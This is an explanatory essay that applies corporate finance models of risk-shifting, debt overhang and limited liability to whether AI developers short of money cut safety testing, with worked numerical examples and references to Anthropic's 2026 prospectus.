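# Risk-taking by firms short of money, and whether it predicts what AI developers do about safety

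## Shares, debt and limited liability: the background

A firm is in financial distress when it can barely make the payments it owes or will probably miss them. Corporate finance theory, which studies how firms raise and spend money, predicts that such a firm will choose differently from a healthy one. Its owners may prefer gambles that its lenders would refuse, and they may stop paying for things whose benefit comes late. Economists have looked for this behaviour mainly in banks and industrial companies, and to some extent in young firms funded by venture capital. The same question arises for companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI). They spend enormous sums on computing and also decide how much to spend on keeping their systems safe, so a developer short of money might cut safety spending first. Whether the theory predicts this depends on what kind of shortage the developer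 has and who would bear the loss if things went wrong.

### Who collects first

A firm can raise money by borrowing or by selling shares. Borrowing creates a fixed claim, which is a sum the firm owes whatever it earns. Leases and non-cancellable purchase contracts also create fixed claims. Shares promise no particular sum, and shareholders own whatever is left after the fixed claims are paid. This ranking matters a great deal when the firm cannot pay its fixed claims in full. It hardly matters while the firm prospers, since lenders receive their interest and the surplus belongs to the shareholders.

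A failing company in the United States can take one of two legal routes, according to the *Investor Bulletin* (2015) from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the share markets. Under Chapter 7 of the bankruptcy law, the company closes and a trustee sells its assets to pay its debts. Under Chapter 11, the company tries to reorganise and carry on, often with new shareholders in place of the old.

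According to the legal reference site FindLaw, secured creditors are paid first. These are lenders, often banks, who hold a right over particular assets, as a mortgage lender does over a house. Unsecured creditors come next, including suppliers, bondholders and usually people with a claim for damages because the firm injured them. The owners come last, and preferred shareholders collect before ordinary ones. Venture capital investors usually hold preferred shares with a liquidation preference, which is the right to receive a set sum, typically their original investment, before ordinary shareholders get anything from a sale or winding-up.

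Suppose a firm owes $50 million to a bank, secured by its buildings, $30 million to its suppliers, and $20 million to injured neighbours who won a lawsuit against it. Investors hold preferred shares with a $25 million preference, and the founders hold the ordinary shares. The table shows what each group would receive, in millions of dollars, at three sale prices. It leaves out legal costs and the right of many preferred shareholders to convert to ordinary shares when that would pay them more.

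| | Claim | Sale at 200 | Sale at 110 | Sale at 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank (secured) | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Suppliers (unsecured) | 30 | 30 | 30 | 12 |
| Injured neighbours (unsecured) | 20 | 20 | 20 | 8 |
| Preferred shareholders | 25 | 25 | 10 | 0 |
| Ordinary shareholders | the rest | 75 | 0 | 0 |

At a sale price of $70 million, the bank takes its $50 million and leaves $20 million for unsecured claims of $50 million, so the suppliers and the neighbours each collect 40 cents on the dollar. The founders get nothing at either $110 million or $70 million. If V is the sale price in millions of dollars, their shares pay max(V − 125, 0), so they keep everything above $125 million while others bear any shortfall below it.

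The founders' loss stops there because of limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose only what they invested. If the founders put in $1 million, they lose that $1 million, and the neighbours cannot recover their missing $12 million from the founders' savings.

The suppliers and the neighbours rank equally, but the neighbours are in a worse position. A supplier or a bank can charge the firm more, ask for security or refuse to deal with it, while the neighbours had none of these options. A neighbour whose case has not yet come to trial must also get a court to set the damages before collecting anything.

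Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, gave economists the standard account of what happens when one party decides and another bears part of the result. They examined the "agency costs" that debt and outside shareholders create, and who bears them. Xu and Farrell (2015), in a set of slides on the paper, divide these costs into what investors spend on watching the firm, what the firm spends on giving them assurances, and the loss that remains anyway. On this account, the original entrepreneur bears the costs. Lenders who foresee a gamble charge for it in advance, so the borrower has a reason to accept restrictions that make the gamble harder. This protects only people who negotiate with the firm beforehand, which leaves out its neighbours.

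### Owing too much and running out of cash

People use "bankrupt" loosely for three different conditions. A firm defaults when it misses a payment or breaks another term of a loan, for example by not paying $2 million of interest due on 1 June. It is insolvent when it owes more than its assets are worth, say $100 million against assets of $80 million. It lacks cash when it cannot pay a bill that is due now, whatever its assets are worth. For example, a firm with a $200 million building and $5 million in the bank cannot pay a $20 million bill due on Friday. Lawyers sometimes call both of the last two conditions insolvency, but the predictions about them differ, so the narrower sense is more useful.

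A firm can be insolvent for years without defaulting. If its loans mature in 2031, for example, it may pay every bill until then. A solvent firm may still default next week if it cannot find a lender quickly enough.

Lenders rarely want to wait for a missed payment, so they use covenants, which are loan conditions that let the lender step in if the borrower breaks them. For example, a bank might require a firm to hold at least $50 million in cash and demand early repayment if the balance drops to $49 million. The firm may be in trouble by then, but it still has cash to put towards repayment.

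A loss-making firm with no loans can also run out of money. Its runway is the time until it uses up its cash. A firm that has $60 million in the bank and spends $5 million a month more than it takes in has a runway of twelve months. Because a firm with no loans has no lenders, theories about owners who gamble at lenders' expense don't apply to it.

Net present value, the last of the basic terms, is today's value of a project's future receipts minus the project's cost. A receipt of C dollars that arrives in t years is worth C/(1 + r)^t today, where r is the yearly return that investors demand. If r is 8 per cent, a project that costs $10 million now and brings in $12 million after two years has a net present value of about $0.3 million, so it is worth doing. At 12 per cent, its net present value is about −$0.4 million. Because r compounds, expensive funding most reduces the value of projects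 that pay off late.

### Four predictions

Economists have drawn four different predictions from these ingredients.

1. **Owners near default choose riskier projects.** The usual name is risk-shifting, or asset substitution. Owners keep the winnings if a long shot comes off, and lenders bear much of the loss if it does not.
2. **Heavy debt stops spending whose gains go to lenders.** This is debt overhang. If a firm owes $100 million and has assets of $80 million, an outlay that adds $15 million of value makes the lenders better off and leaves the owners with nothing, so the owners will not pay for it.
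3. **Lack of cash cuts whatever pays off last.** A firm with a financing constraint cannot raise money even for spending that is worth its cost. It may have no debt.
4. **A firm ignores harm beyond what it can pay.** Such a firm is judgment-proof. With $1 billion of assets, its owners lose the same amount whether an accident does $1 billion of damage or $50 billion.

These predictions can conflict. Risk-shifting would lead a firm to start a speculative research project with a small chance of a huge return, but a financing constraint would lead it to cancel the same project because the return is years away. The remedies also differ. New money from shareholders ends a financing constraint but does much less for a firm with a debt overhang, because it first makes the existing loans safer, which is why shareholders hesitate to provide it. A firm with no debt and a long runway can still be judgment-proof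 if its product could do enough damage.

### What an AI developer sells, buys and spends on safety

A frontier AI developer trains the most capable general-purpose AI models and sells access to them, along with applications such as programming assistants. It mainly buys compute, the chips and data centres it uses to train models and run them for customers, and it competes for skilled researchers. Anthropic (2026), the American developer of the Claude models, is a convenient example because it had to publish a prospectus before its share offering, which closed in November 2026. It was not short of money, with over $130 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. Its revenue depends largely on customer usage, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports the company's warning that slow growth could strain its cash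 and raise the risk of default. Part of the reason is its purchase commitments, which are contracts to buy computing capacity in future years. Anthropic must pay for its largest cloud contracts "regardless of actual usage", according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi. Such a contract is a fixed claim, much like a loan, even though the company has borrowed nothing under it.

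Safety spending is the money, compute, staff and time that a developer devotes to testing, safeguards and alignment research (work on making models pursue what their designers intend). Testing includes checking before release whether a model could help someone attack a computer network. Safeguards include classifiers, which are programs that screen for dangerous uses of a model. Holding a model back also counts, even though it involves no direct payment.

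Delay may well be the most expensive part of safety work. Anthropic put off training a new model for more than a month while it strengthened its defences against the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80 per cent of the company's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old. Customers who move quickly to a new model might keep paying for the old one if the new one came late, so a delay doesn't necessarily put all of that revenue at risk. But a month is a large part of a six-month selling period. The owners had a commercial reason to accept this particular delay, because it also protected the company's most valuable property. Work that mostly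 benefits outsiders is a harder test of what a developer will do when money is tight.

Anthropic's draft prospectus gave no figure for spending on safety research, although it acknowledged that this research competes with model development for compute, money and researchers, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. The company has published figures for compute. In a sample week in July 2026, about 6 per cent of the compute it used for AI research went to safety, as did 12 per cent of the compute for research that AI itself carried out, according to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI*. Anthropic called the figures conservative because it counted work that advanced safety and capability equally as capability work. But they are the company's own figures for one week, and they cover only research compute,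 so they leave out staff and delay.

Safety's share of research compute can also mislead, because it can fall while the amount rises. If a developer triples its research compute and safety's share falls from 6 to 4 per cent, safety research has twice the compute it had before. Counting publications gives another measure. *How much of AI labs research is safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used a language model to classify developers' research outputs as safety or other work by their titles, and estimated how the safety share changed over time. The post warns against directly comparing Google DeepMind with OpenAI and Anthropic, because a paper listed in an index is not equivalent to a post on the company's front page. Titles also cover only what a developer chose to publish, and do not show whether it shortened a test.

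All four predictions are about owners, but the people who make decisions at an AI developer may not be its owners. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people materially affected by its conduct and a stated public purpose, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A company controlled by the founders holds a single share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters and no claim on profits. A separate trust can elect most of the board through shares that also carry no economic rights. Neither holder would profit from a successful gamble through these shares, though the founders may gain through other shares they own. It is unclear how well this arrangement would hold up in a cash crisis.

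### One omission, several explanations

Suppose a developer drops a planned two-month safety test and releases its model at once. If it has loans falling due that it cannot repay, the release may be a gamble with the lenders' money. Or its debt may be so large that the lenders would get the benefit of keeping customers and avoiding lawsuits years later, so the owners see no reason to fund the test. A start-up with no debt and four months of cash might skip the test because waiting two months would use up half its remaining time. A developer with no debt and enough cash for years might skip it because the worst accident would cost far more than the company is worth, and limited liability means the owners would not have to pay the excess.

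That last case depends on the difference between harm to the public and harm to shareholders. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing has little about the risks to everyone else. This is not very surprising, because a prospectus exists to inform people who might buy shares. Harm to outsiders affects people as shareholders only to the extent that the company loses customers or pays fines or damages.

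Evidence for one of the four predictions therefore does not establish another. Evidence that insolvent banks gamble tells us little about how a debt-free developer will act when it is about to run out of cash. Evidence that cash-poor manufacturers cut research does not show that they take bigger risks. Neither result shows how a rich company treats a catastrophe it could never pay for.

Rivalry can also lead a developer with ample cash to drop the two-month test, for example when a competitor is about to release a model. Anthropic concedes in its prospectus, according to Yeni Şafak, that its models may improve more slowly than those of rivals who take fewer precautions. To tell a case of rivalry from the others, an observer would need to know the developer's debts and cash at the time, and what its rivals were about to do.

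## Models of risk-taking near default

The prediction that owners near default choose riskier projects follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose a firm holds $60 million in cash, has no other assets, and must repay its lenders $100 million in a year. For simplicity, cash earns no interest and everyone judges a gamble by its average result. If the firm keeps the cash safe, the lenders collect $60 million and the owners get nothing.

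The firm could instead put the whole $60 million into a project that will pay $150 million with probability 0.3 and nothing otherwise. The project's expected payoff is 0.3 × 150 = $45 million, which is less than it costs, but the owners should still want it. If it succeeds, they repay the $100 million and keep $50 million, so their shares rise in value from nothing to 0.3 × 50 = $15 million. The lenders' claim falls from $60 million to 0.3 × 100 = $30 million. Half of the lenders' $30 million loss goes to the owners, and the other half is the amount by which the project's cost exceeds its expected payoff.

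### Where the owners' preference flips

An owner without debts would refuse this project, since it swaps $60 million for $45 million. In the table below, only the debt changes. Amounts are in millions of dollars. The last column gives the lowest chance of success at which the owners would want the project, if success still paid 150.

| Debt | Owners' value if cash is safe | Owners' value with the project | Owners' gain | Lenders' loss | Chance of success owners need |
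|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 45 | −15 | 0 | above 40% |
| 10 | 50 | 42 | −8 | 7 | above 36% |
| 21.4 | 38.6 | 38.6 | 0 | 15 | above 30% |
| 40 | 20 | 33 | 13 | 28 | above 18% |
| 60 | 0 | 27 | 27 | 42 | above 0% |
| 100 | 0 | 15 | 15 | 30 | above 0% |
| 140 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 18 | above 0% |

If D is the debt in millions, and D is no more than 60, the owners get 60 − D from playing safe and 0.3(150 − D) from the project. These are equal when D is 15/0.7, or about 21.4, and above that, the project is worth more to the owners. So the owners of a firm that has $60 million in the bank and owes $25 million prefer the project, even though the firm looks sound.

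The owners prefer the risky project even at this low level of debt because it can lose everything, which puts a large loss on the lenders. A milder project that paid either $90 million or $20 million with equal chances would destroy only $5 million of value, but the owners would not want it until the debt passed $30 million.

### Shares as an option

Let V be the value of the firm's assets when its debt, D, falls due. The owners receive max(V − D, 0), and the lenders receive the smaller of V and D. The owners' payoff is that of a call option, a contract that gives its holder the right, but no duty, to buy something at a fixed price on a fixed date. As Jensen and Meckling describe it, the owners have the right to buy the firm back from the lenders for D. They use that right if V exceeds D and otherwise leave the firm to the lenders.

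An option becomes more valuable when the outcome becomes more uncertain. Suppose a firm owes 100 and its assets will certainly be worth 100, so its shares are worthless. If the assets will instead be worth either 80 or 120, with equal probability, their average value is still 100, but the shares are worth 10 because they pay 20 half the time. With outcomes of 50 and 150, the shares are worth 25. The shareholders' gain comes entirely from the lenders, whose claim falls from 100 to 90 and then to 75.

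This happens because the owners' payoff has a kink at V = D. Above that point they gain a dollar for every extra dollar of assets, and below it they have nothing further to lose. A payoff that bends upwards like this is called convex. Spreading out the possible outcomes around the same average never lowers the value of a convex payoff and usually raises it.

Merton (1974), in *On the Pricing of Corporate Debt*, is one of the works that Jensen and Meckling cite for the general result that shares gain value as the variance of the firm's outcomes rises. They use the option formula that Black and Scholes published in 1973. With A for the value of the assets today and S for the value of the shares, it is

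S = A·N(d₁) − D·e^(−rT)·N(d₂),

where d₁ = [ln(A/D) + (r + σ²/2)T]/(σ√T) and d₂ = d₁ − σ√T. T is the time in years until the debt falls due, r is the interest rate on a riskless loan, and σ is the yearly volatility of the assets. N(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) falls below x.

Extra risk is worth most to a firm's owners when its debt is close to the value of its assets. For example, suppose a firm has assets worth $100 million today, its debt is due in one year and the interest rate is zero. If it owes $100 million, doubling the volatility of its assets from 20 to 40 per cent raises the value of its shares from about $8 million to about $16 million. If it owes only $50 million, the same change adds about $0.5 million, because the firm will almost certainly repay its debt either way. If it owes $200 million, the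 change adds about $0.9 million.

The formula assumes that the value of a firm's assets does not depend on how much the firm owes. Jensen and Meckling point out that this cannot be strictly right if debt leads owners to choose worse projects, because the debt then affects what the assets are worth. The formula is still a good guide to the direction of the incentive, but less so to its size.

### Who pays for the gamble

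Jensen and Meckling start with two investments that have the same cost and market value, but one has much more uncertain results. An owner who must choose between them before borrowing has no preference. An owner who borrows on a promise to make the steadier investment and then makes the riskier one takes money from the lenders. Jensen and Meckling compare this to playing poker with money borrowed at a fixed interest rate, with the player's own liability limited to a very small stake.

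The switch can pay even if the riskier investment is worth less in total. Write B for the value of the debt and W for the value of the whole firm, with 1 for the steadier investment and 2 for the riskier one. The owners' gain is then

S₂ − S₁ = (B₁ − B₂) − (W₁ − W₂).

In the worked example this is 30 − 15 = 15. The owners gain whenever the transfer from the lenders is larger than the value destroyed.

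But lenders can anticipate this. Suppose an owner has the $60 million in a debt-free firm and wants to borrow against it for personal use, and the lenders know about the long-shot project. If the owner promised to repay $20 million, they would lend the full $20 million, because an owner with so little debt would keep the cash safe. If the owner promised $40 million, they would lend only 0.3 × 40 = $12 million, because the owner would gamble and have a 30% chance of being able to repay. To borrow $30 million, the owner would have to promise $100 million, and would then take the gamble. The lenders would break even on average. The owner would have $30 million in cash and shares worth $15 million, for a total of $45 million, which is $15 million less than the firm was worth before.

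The owner bears the loss of the missing $15 million. Charging in advance protects the lenders, but it does not stop the gamble. A lender who set a low rate when the firm was healthy, without allowing for how far it might fall, is still unprotected. Galai and Masulis, in *The option pricing model and the risk factor of stock*, studied unanticipated changes of this kind and showed that they can affect a firm's debt and its shares differently.

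Fama and Miller suggested in 1972 that the conflict was probably unimportant in practice. They argued that an investment worth more than it costs generally makes the shares more valuable and the debt safer. Jensen and Meckling replied that the conflict's importance was an empirical question, and that owners could sometimes gain from projects that reduced the firm's total value. Both points seem right. A firm with plenty of good projects has little reason to take bad ones, so the theory applies most where good projects are scarce or too small to pay off the debt.

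### Near default and past it

In the table, the owners' gain is largest when the debt is 60, the point where the firm becomes insolvent. With less debt, the owners have more of their own money at stake, and with more debt, the lenders take more of the winnings.

The last column, which gives the chance of success the owners need, is a better measure of how reckless they would be. That chance falls as the debt grows and reaches zero at the point of insolvency. Beyond that point, playing safe leaves the owners with nothing, so they will accept any gamble that could clear the debt, however unlikely it is to succeed. For example, suppose the firm owes $100 million and the project has a 1 per cent chance of paying $150 million. On average, the project pays $1.5 million, the owners gain $500,000 and the lenders lose $59 million.

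Gambling for resurrection is the limiting case of risk-shifting. The usual example is the American savings institutions that stayed open in the 1980s after becoming insolvent.

Owners may also start taking extra risk well before default, depending on how much it slows the firm's growth. Reindl and Schandlbauer (2014), in *Do bond covenants prevent asset substitution*, model a firm that can raise the risk of its cash flow once, in exchange for slower growth. The owners choose how far the cash flow must fall before they switch. They wait until default is close if the switch would slow growth a lot, but may switch while the firm is still paying its interest comfortably if it would slow growth only a little.

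### What holds owners back

The worked example leaves out several things that can make owners prefer safety even when the firm has a lot of debt.

**Franchise value.** A firm that fails loses its future profits. Suppose survival is worth an extra F million to the owners. If the firm's debt D is at most 60, safety now gives them 60 − D + F, and the project gives them 0.3(150 − D + F). They prefer safety when D is below 21.4 + F. A franchise worth $20 million therefore raises the level of debt at which they start to gamble from about $21 million to about $41 million.

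The restraint disappears once the firm would fail anyway. With debt of $100 million, the firm fails if it makes the safe choice, and the owners lose the franchise. They can keep it only by winning the gamble, so franchise value makes the gamble more attractive. The franchise may also shrink before the firm fails. Jensen and Meckling give the example of computer manufacturers, whose customers depend on them for maintenance and software and so have reason to avoid a manufacturer that might go bankrupt.

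**The need to borrow again.** A good record with lenders is a kind of franchise too. *Reputation Acquisition in Debt Markets* (Diamond, 1989) models a market in which some borrowers have only safe projects, some have only risky ones, and some can choose. Lenders can see whether a borrower has defaulted before, but not which project it picks. At first they charge every borrower the same rate. If many borrowers are bad risks, that rate is high, and borrowers with a choice prefer the risky project.

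Over time, defaults remove many of the borrowers who have only risky projects, so lenders charge lower rates to those who remain. A clean record becomes valuable because it gives access to cheap loans, and a single default destroys much of that value. Borrowers who can choose between safe and risky projects therefore switch to safe ones once they have survived long enough, and stay with them. If few borrowers are bad risks to begin with, concern for reputation can lead those with a choice to pick safe projects from the start.

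This does not restrain young firms with short records, which Diamond expects to rely most on covenants and monitoring by banks. It also does not restrain a firm that does not expect to borrow again. For a single loan, his borrower chooses the safe project only if the repayment is no more than (G − πB)/(1 − π), where G is the payoff of the safe project and the risky project pays B with probability π. With G = 60, B = 150 and π = 0.3, this limit is 21.4, the same as before.

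A debt covenant can forbid particular actions, such as selling assets or buying another company, but a rule against every kind of excessive risk is hard to write. Jensen and Meckling thought complete protection would need terms covering most of the firm's operations, so lenders would almost have to run the business themselves.

Other covenants work by changing what the owners stand to lose. Reindl and Schandlbauer study covenants that put a firm in default when its cash flow no longer covers its interest or its net worth falls too low. Such a covenant triggers default while the shares still have some value, so the owners still have something to lose.

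Suppose a firm has assets of $60 million, owes $40 million, and has agreed to a covenant that lets its lenders take over if its assets fall below $50 million. The costs of a takeover would leave nothing for the owners. The owners are considering a bet with equal chances of taking the assets to $75 million or $45 million. Without the covenant, their shares would be worth $35 million or $5 million, an average of $20 million, which is what they are worth now. With the covenant, the shares would be worth $35 million or nothing, an average of $17.5 million, so the owners turn the bet down.

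Reindl and Schandlbauer fitted their model to 176 American firms that defaulted between 2000 and 2013. Firms whose bonds had no covenants tended to raise their risk just before default. By the model's estimates, the volatility of their cash flow rose from 37 to 86 per cent, compared with a rise from 20 to 51 per cent for firms with covenants. But many of the firms with covenants seem to have increased their risk years earlier. The estimates are therefore better evidence that covenants prevent a last-minute gamble than that they keep a firm's risk low throughout. The sample also excludes firms that avoided default, including any that a covenant may have saved.

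Covenants can also be costly, because they can push a firm into default when it would otherwise have recovered. Reindl and Schandlbauer estimate that for the average firm without covenants, this cost would have been larger than the cost of risk-shifting.

**Managers who fear for their jobs.** The theory treats managers as owners, but a manager may lose their salary and reputation when the firm fails. Hirshleifer and Thakor (1992), in *Managerial Conservatism, Project Choice, and Debt*, show that managers who want to build a reputation favour relatively safe projects. This brings their interests closer to the lenders', even though shareholders hire and fire them.

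Paying managers in shares does not necessarily undo this. Parrino, Poteshman and Weisbach modeled a risk-averse manager at a firm with debt, using data on public companies to set the model's parameters. In the model, managers who held shares still preferred safe projects to risky ones, even though a risky project could shift wealth from lenders to shareholders. This was partly because extra risk changes the firm's expected bankruptcy costs and the tax it saves by deducting interest.

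Fear of losing the job, like franchise value, restrains a manager only while caution can still save the firm. In the worked example, suppose the manager owns 5 per cent of the shares and values keeping the job at $3 million. If the firm owes $40 million, keeping the cash safe is worth 0.05 × 20 + 3 = $4 million to the manager, and the gamble is worth 0.05 × 33 + 0.3 × 3 = $2.55 million. The manager keeps the cash safe, although the other shareholders would prefer the gamble. If the firm owes $100 million, it is certain to fail without the gamble, and the manager would lose the job. The gamble is worth 0.3 × (0.05 × 50 + 3) = $1.65 million to the manager, who therefore takes it.

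### Short-term debt as discipline or as a trap

Many economists have thought that short-term loans discourage risk-shifting, because the lender can reassess the firm every few months. Suppose a firm has $60 million in cash and a $40 million loan, and can either keep the cash safe or spend it all on a project with a 30% chance of returning $150 million and a 70% chance of returning nothing. The firm must renew the loan after choosing but before knowing the result. If the lender sees that the firm has chosen the project, it will ask for a promised repayment of $133 million, since a 30% chance of receiving that is worth about $40 million. The owners' shares are then worth 0.3 × (150 − 133), or about $5 million, compared with $20 million if the firm had kept the cash. The owners now bear the project's whole expected loss of $15 million, so they no longer want it.

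Huberman and Repullo (2013) find a similar effect in a model of a bank that borrows first and chooses its risk afterwards. Short-term debt can restrain the bank's risk-taking, but it can also force the sale of assets worth keeping. Djembissi (2011), in *Excessive risk taking and the maturity structure of debt*, finds that short-term debt limits what owners can take from lenders, but the firm borrows less and so loses some of the tax savings that come with debt.

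In *Short-Term Debt and Incentives for Risk-Taking*, Della Seta, Morellec and Zucchi (2019) reach the opposite conclusion for firms that cannot easily raise money from shareholders. The firm in their model earns a profit on average but has good and bad spells. Part of its debt is always falling due, and the firm replaces it by selling new debt at the market price. If the new debt sells for less than the old debt it replaces, the firm must pay the difference from its cash. If the cash runs out, the firm closes and the owners get nothing.

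With long-term debt, the owners of such a firm are cautious. They expect profits for as long as it stays open, and extra volatility only makes an accidental closure more likely. Short-term debt can reverse this. After a run of bad results, investors think default is more likely and pay less for the new debt. The firm then has to use more of its own cash to repay the old debt, which makes default more likely still, so the next issue sells for even less. Once these losses exceed the firm's income, its cash shrinks on average, which Della Seta and colleagues call a "rollover trap". Continuing without extra risk now leads towards closure, so the owners prefer more risk.

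Their main example shows how short the debt has to be. For every 100 of assets, the firm owes 75 and earns 3.78 a year after interest and tax. If it closed, the lenders would recover 55. When the cash has almost run out, new debt with a face value of 75 therefore sells for only 55, or 54.45 after the costs of issuing it. Replacing all the debt would cost the firm 20.55. If the debt lasts one year on average, the firm loses money at a rate of 20.55 a year against an income of 3.78. If it lasts ten years, the loss is about 2.1 a year and the firm still makes a profit. The dividing line is 20.55/3.78, or about 5.4 years. In general the critical maturity is

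M = [P − (1 − κ)ℓ] / [(1 − θ)(μ − C)],

where P is the debt, ℓ is what the assets fetch in a liquidation, κ is the share of new debt that goes on issue costs, θ is the tax rate, μ is yearly earnings and C is yearly interest. A less profitable firm, or one whose assets would sell for little, has a longer critical maturity, so more kinds of debt can put it in the trap.

The model also differs from the standard account in what lenders want. When cash is almost gone, lenders may favour extra risk too, because their own payments are in danger. Owners and lenders therefore conflict somewhat earlier, when cash is low but not yet almost gone.

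The two views differ mainly because their assumptions about the owners differ. In the older models, the owners can add money whenever they like and decide when to give up. In the model of Della Seta and colleagues, they are partly or wholly cut off from new money, so a few bad months can close a firm they would have wanted to keep. The newer assumption seems more realistic for a firm in trouble during a credit squeeze, and the older one for a firm with rich and willing backers. The gambles in the newer model are also fair bets, such as positions in futures contracts, which neither gain nor lose money on average. The model is therefore better at explaining why owners might speculate than why they would take on a project as poor as the one in the worked example.

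### When the prediction applies

Owners or managers should be expected to shift risk onto lenders only if all of these conditions hold.

1. **The firm has large fixed claims compared with its assets.** A debt-free firm that takes long shots because it has fallen behind its rivals has a different reason.
2. **Someone else bears the losses.** The owners have limited liability and have not guaranteed the debts themselves.
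3. **The people in charge gain from a win and have less to lose from a failure.** Franchise value, future borrowing, jobs and reputations can all outweigh the gain, at least while caution could still save the firm. Holders of convertible claims or liquidation preferences may also want different risks from ordinary shareholders.
4. **A suitable gamble exists.** It must be large enough to make a difference to the debt, and it must pay off before the lenders take control.
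5. **The lenders cannot stop it or charge for it in time.** They may be unable to see the change, or their covenants may not cover it, or their loans may not fall due until after the gamble is over.

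## Models of cuts to long-term spending

Debt can make a bad gamble attractive to a firm's owners, and it can also discourage them from spending that is worth its cost. Suppose a firm must repay $100 million in a year, when its assets are equally likely to be worth $60 million or $140 million. The owners could spend $10 million of their own money on a safety programme that would raise the bad outcome from $60 million to $90 million and leave the good one unchanged. As before, there is no interest and everyone judges by average results.

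The programme is worth 0.5 × $30 million = $15 million, $5 million more than it costs. But the owners get nothing in the bad case even with the programme, because $90 million still falls short of the debt, and they get $40 million in the good case either way. Their shares are worth $20 million with or without the programme, so they would spend $10 million for no return. The whole benefit would go to the lenders, whose claim would rise from $80 million to $95 million.

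### Debt overhang

*Determinants of Corporate Borrowing* (Myers, 1976) gave the standard analysis of this problem. In its simplest model, a firm's only asset is the chance to make one investment. The firm learns the investment's value, V, and then decides whether to pay the cost, I. Without debt, it invests whenever V is greater than I. If it owes lenders P, payable after the investment decision, its owners put in money only when V is greater than I + P.

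For example, suppose an investment costs $10 million and will be worth $15 million, $25 million or $35 million, with equal chances. A debt-free firm would always invest, so the opportunity is worth $15 million on average after subtracting the cost. If the firm owes $14 million, it passes up the investment when it would be worth only $15 million, and the opportunity's average value falls to $13.3 million. If it owes $24 million, it invests only in the best case, and the average value falls to $8.3 million.

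Too much debt also hurts the lenders. A promise of $14 million is worth about $9.3 million to them, but a promise of $24 million is worth only $8 million, because with the larger debt the firm more often does nothing and has no money to repay them. This limits how much the firm can borrow, whatever interest it offers. As with risk-shifting, the original owners bear the loss if lenders foresee it.

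Myers applied the argument to new factories and also to maintenance, advertising, training and research. A firm can choose to stop spending on any of these, or on safety testing, but most firms lose value if they do.

Myers considered a ban on dividends a partial solution to the problem, because a firm that cannot pay out its cash has to do something else with it. But he pointed out that the owners would still prefer risky uses to safe ones. In the example above, suppose the firm already holds $10 million in cash, which is included in the $60 million or $140 million. If it spends this cash on the programme, its assets will be worth $80 million or $130 million. The value of the owners' shares would fall from $20 million to $15 million, so they would rather leave the cash in the bank.

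### Getting the lenders to contribute

Because the programme is worth more than it costs, the lenders and owners could strike a bargain that leaves both better off. The lenders could reduce the debt to $82 million on condition that the owners pay for the programme. The firm could then repay its debt even in the bad case, so the lenders would get $82 million for certain, compared with an average of $80 million before. The owners would spend $10 million and hold shares worth $33 million, which would leave them $3 million better off than without the bargain.

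If the lenders reduced the debt to $82 million without requiring the firm to run the programme, the owners would do better to skip it and keep shares worth $29 million. The lenders therefore have to be able to check that the firm runs the programme properly.

New money that ranks ahead of the old debt can also work, if it earns enough in the bad case. The owners could lend the firm the $10 million themselves, in return for the first $24 million of its assets. In the bad case they would collect $24 million and the old lenders would get the remaining $66 million. In the good case the old lenders would still receive their $100 million, and the owners would have $40 million in all. The table compares the average amounts under these arrangements, in millions of dollars. The owners' figures are net of their spending on the programme.

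| Arrangement | Old lenders | Owners |
|---|---|---|
| No programme | 80 | 20 |
| Owners pay, debt unchanged | 95 | 10 |
| Owners pay, debt cut to 82 | 82 | 23 |
| Owners lend 10 and collect the first 24 | 83 | 22 |
| Outsider lends 10 and collects the first 10 | 90 | 15 |

The last row shows that giving a new lender seniority is not enough by itself. An outside lender who was repaid first would be willing to lend at no interest, since the firm could repay the loan in either case. But the owners would bear the repayment in the good case, so they would still lose $5 million. They would agree to the loan only if the old lenders also gave something up.

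Phillips and Sertsios (2011) explain in *How Do Firm Financial Conditions Affect Product Quality and Pricing?* that American bankruptcy law makes it easier for a firm in Chapter 11 to borrow, because a judge can let new loans rank ahead of its existing debt. This gives the firm money to invest and reduces the debt overhang. But lenders who expect to lose their priority will lend less at the start. Hackbarth and Mauer (2009) found that the best arrangement gives the first lenders some priority, to improve the owners' incentives to invest, but keeps some for later lenders so that the firm can borrow again.

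Bargains of this kind often fail. Myers noted that lenders need to know what the spending is worth, and the owners have a reason to understate it. Lenders could find out only by watching the firm closely, which is expensive. Bargaining is harder still when many bondholders hold the debt. Gertner and Scharfstein (1991), in *A Theory of Workouts and the Effects of Reorganization Law*, showed that bondholders' difficulty in acting together distorts investment when a firm tries to restructure its debts. In their model, Chapter 11 increases investment, but the extra investment is worth making only for firms with certain mixes of debt.

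The problem is easiest to solve before the firm borrows. If lenders could be sure the firm would carry out the programme, they would lend $95 million instead of $80 million in return for a promise of $100 million. The extra $15 million would more than cover the programme's cost, so the owners would want to commit to it. But once they had the loan, they would want to drop the programme. Myers thought a contract requiring good investment decisions would be almost impossible to enforce, because managers usually control the estimates of what an investment is worth. He thought the firm could make an enforceable promise by setting the money aside in advance. An AI developer might do this by paying an outside testing company a non-refundable fee up front. The drawback is that the developer would have to go through with the tests even if they turned out to be pointless.

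Owners also care more about the bad case, and have more to lose from a gamble, if they expect to keep something after a default. Suppose they could bargain for a fifth of whatever the firm was then worth. The programme would bring them 0.5 × 0.2 × $30 million = $3 million. They still wouldn't pay $10 million for it, but they would pay for a similar programme costing $2 million.

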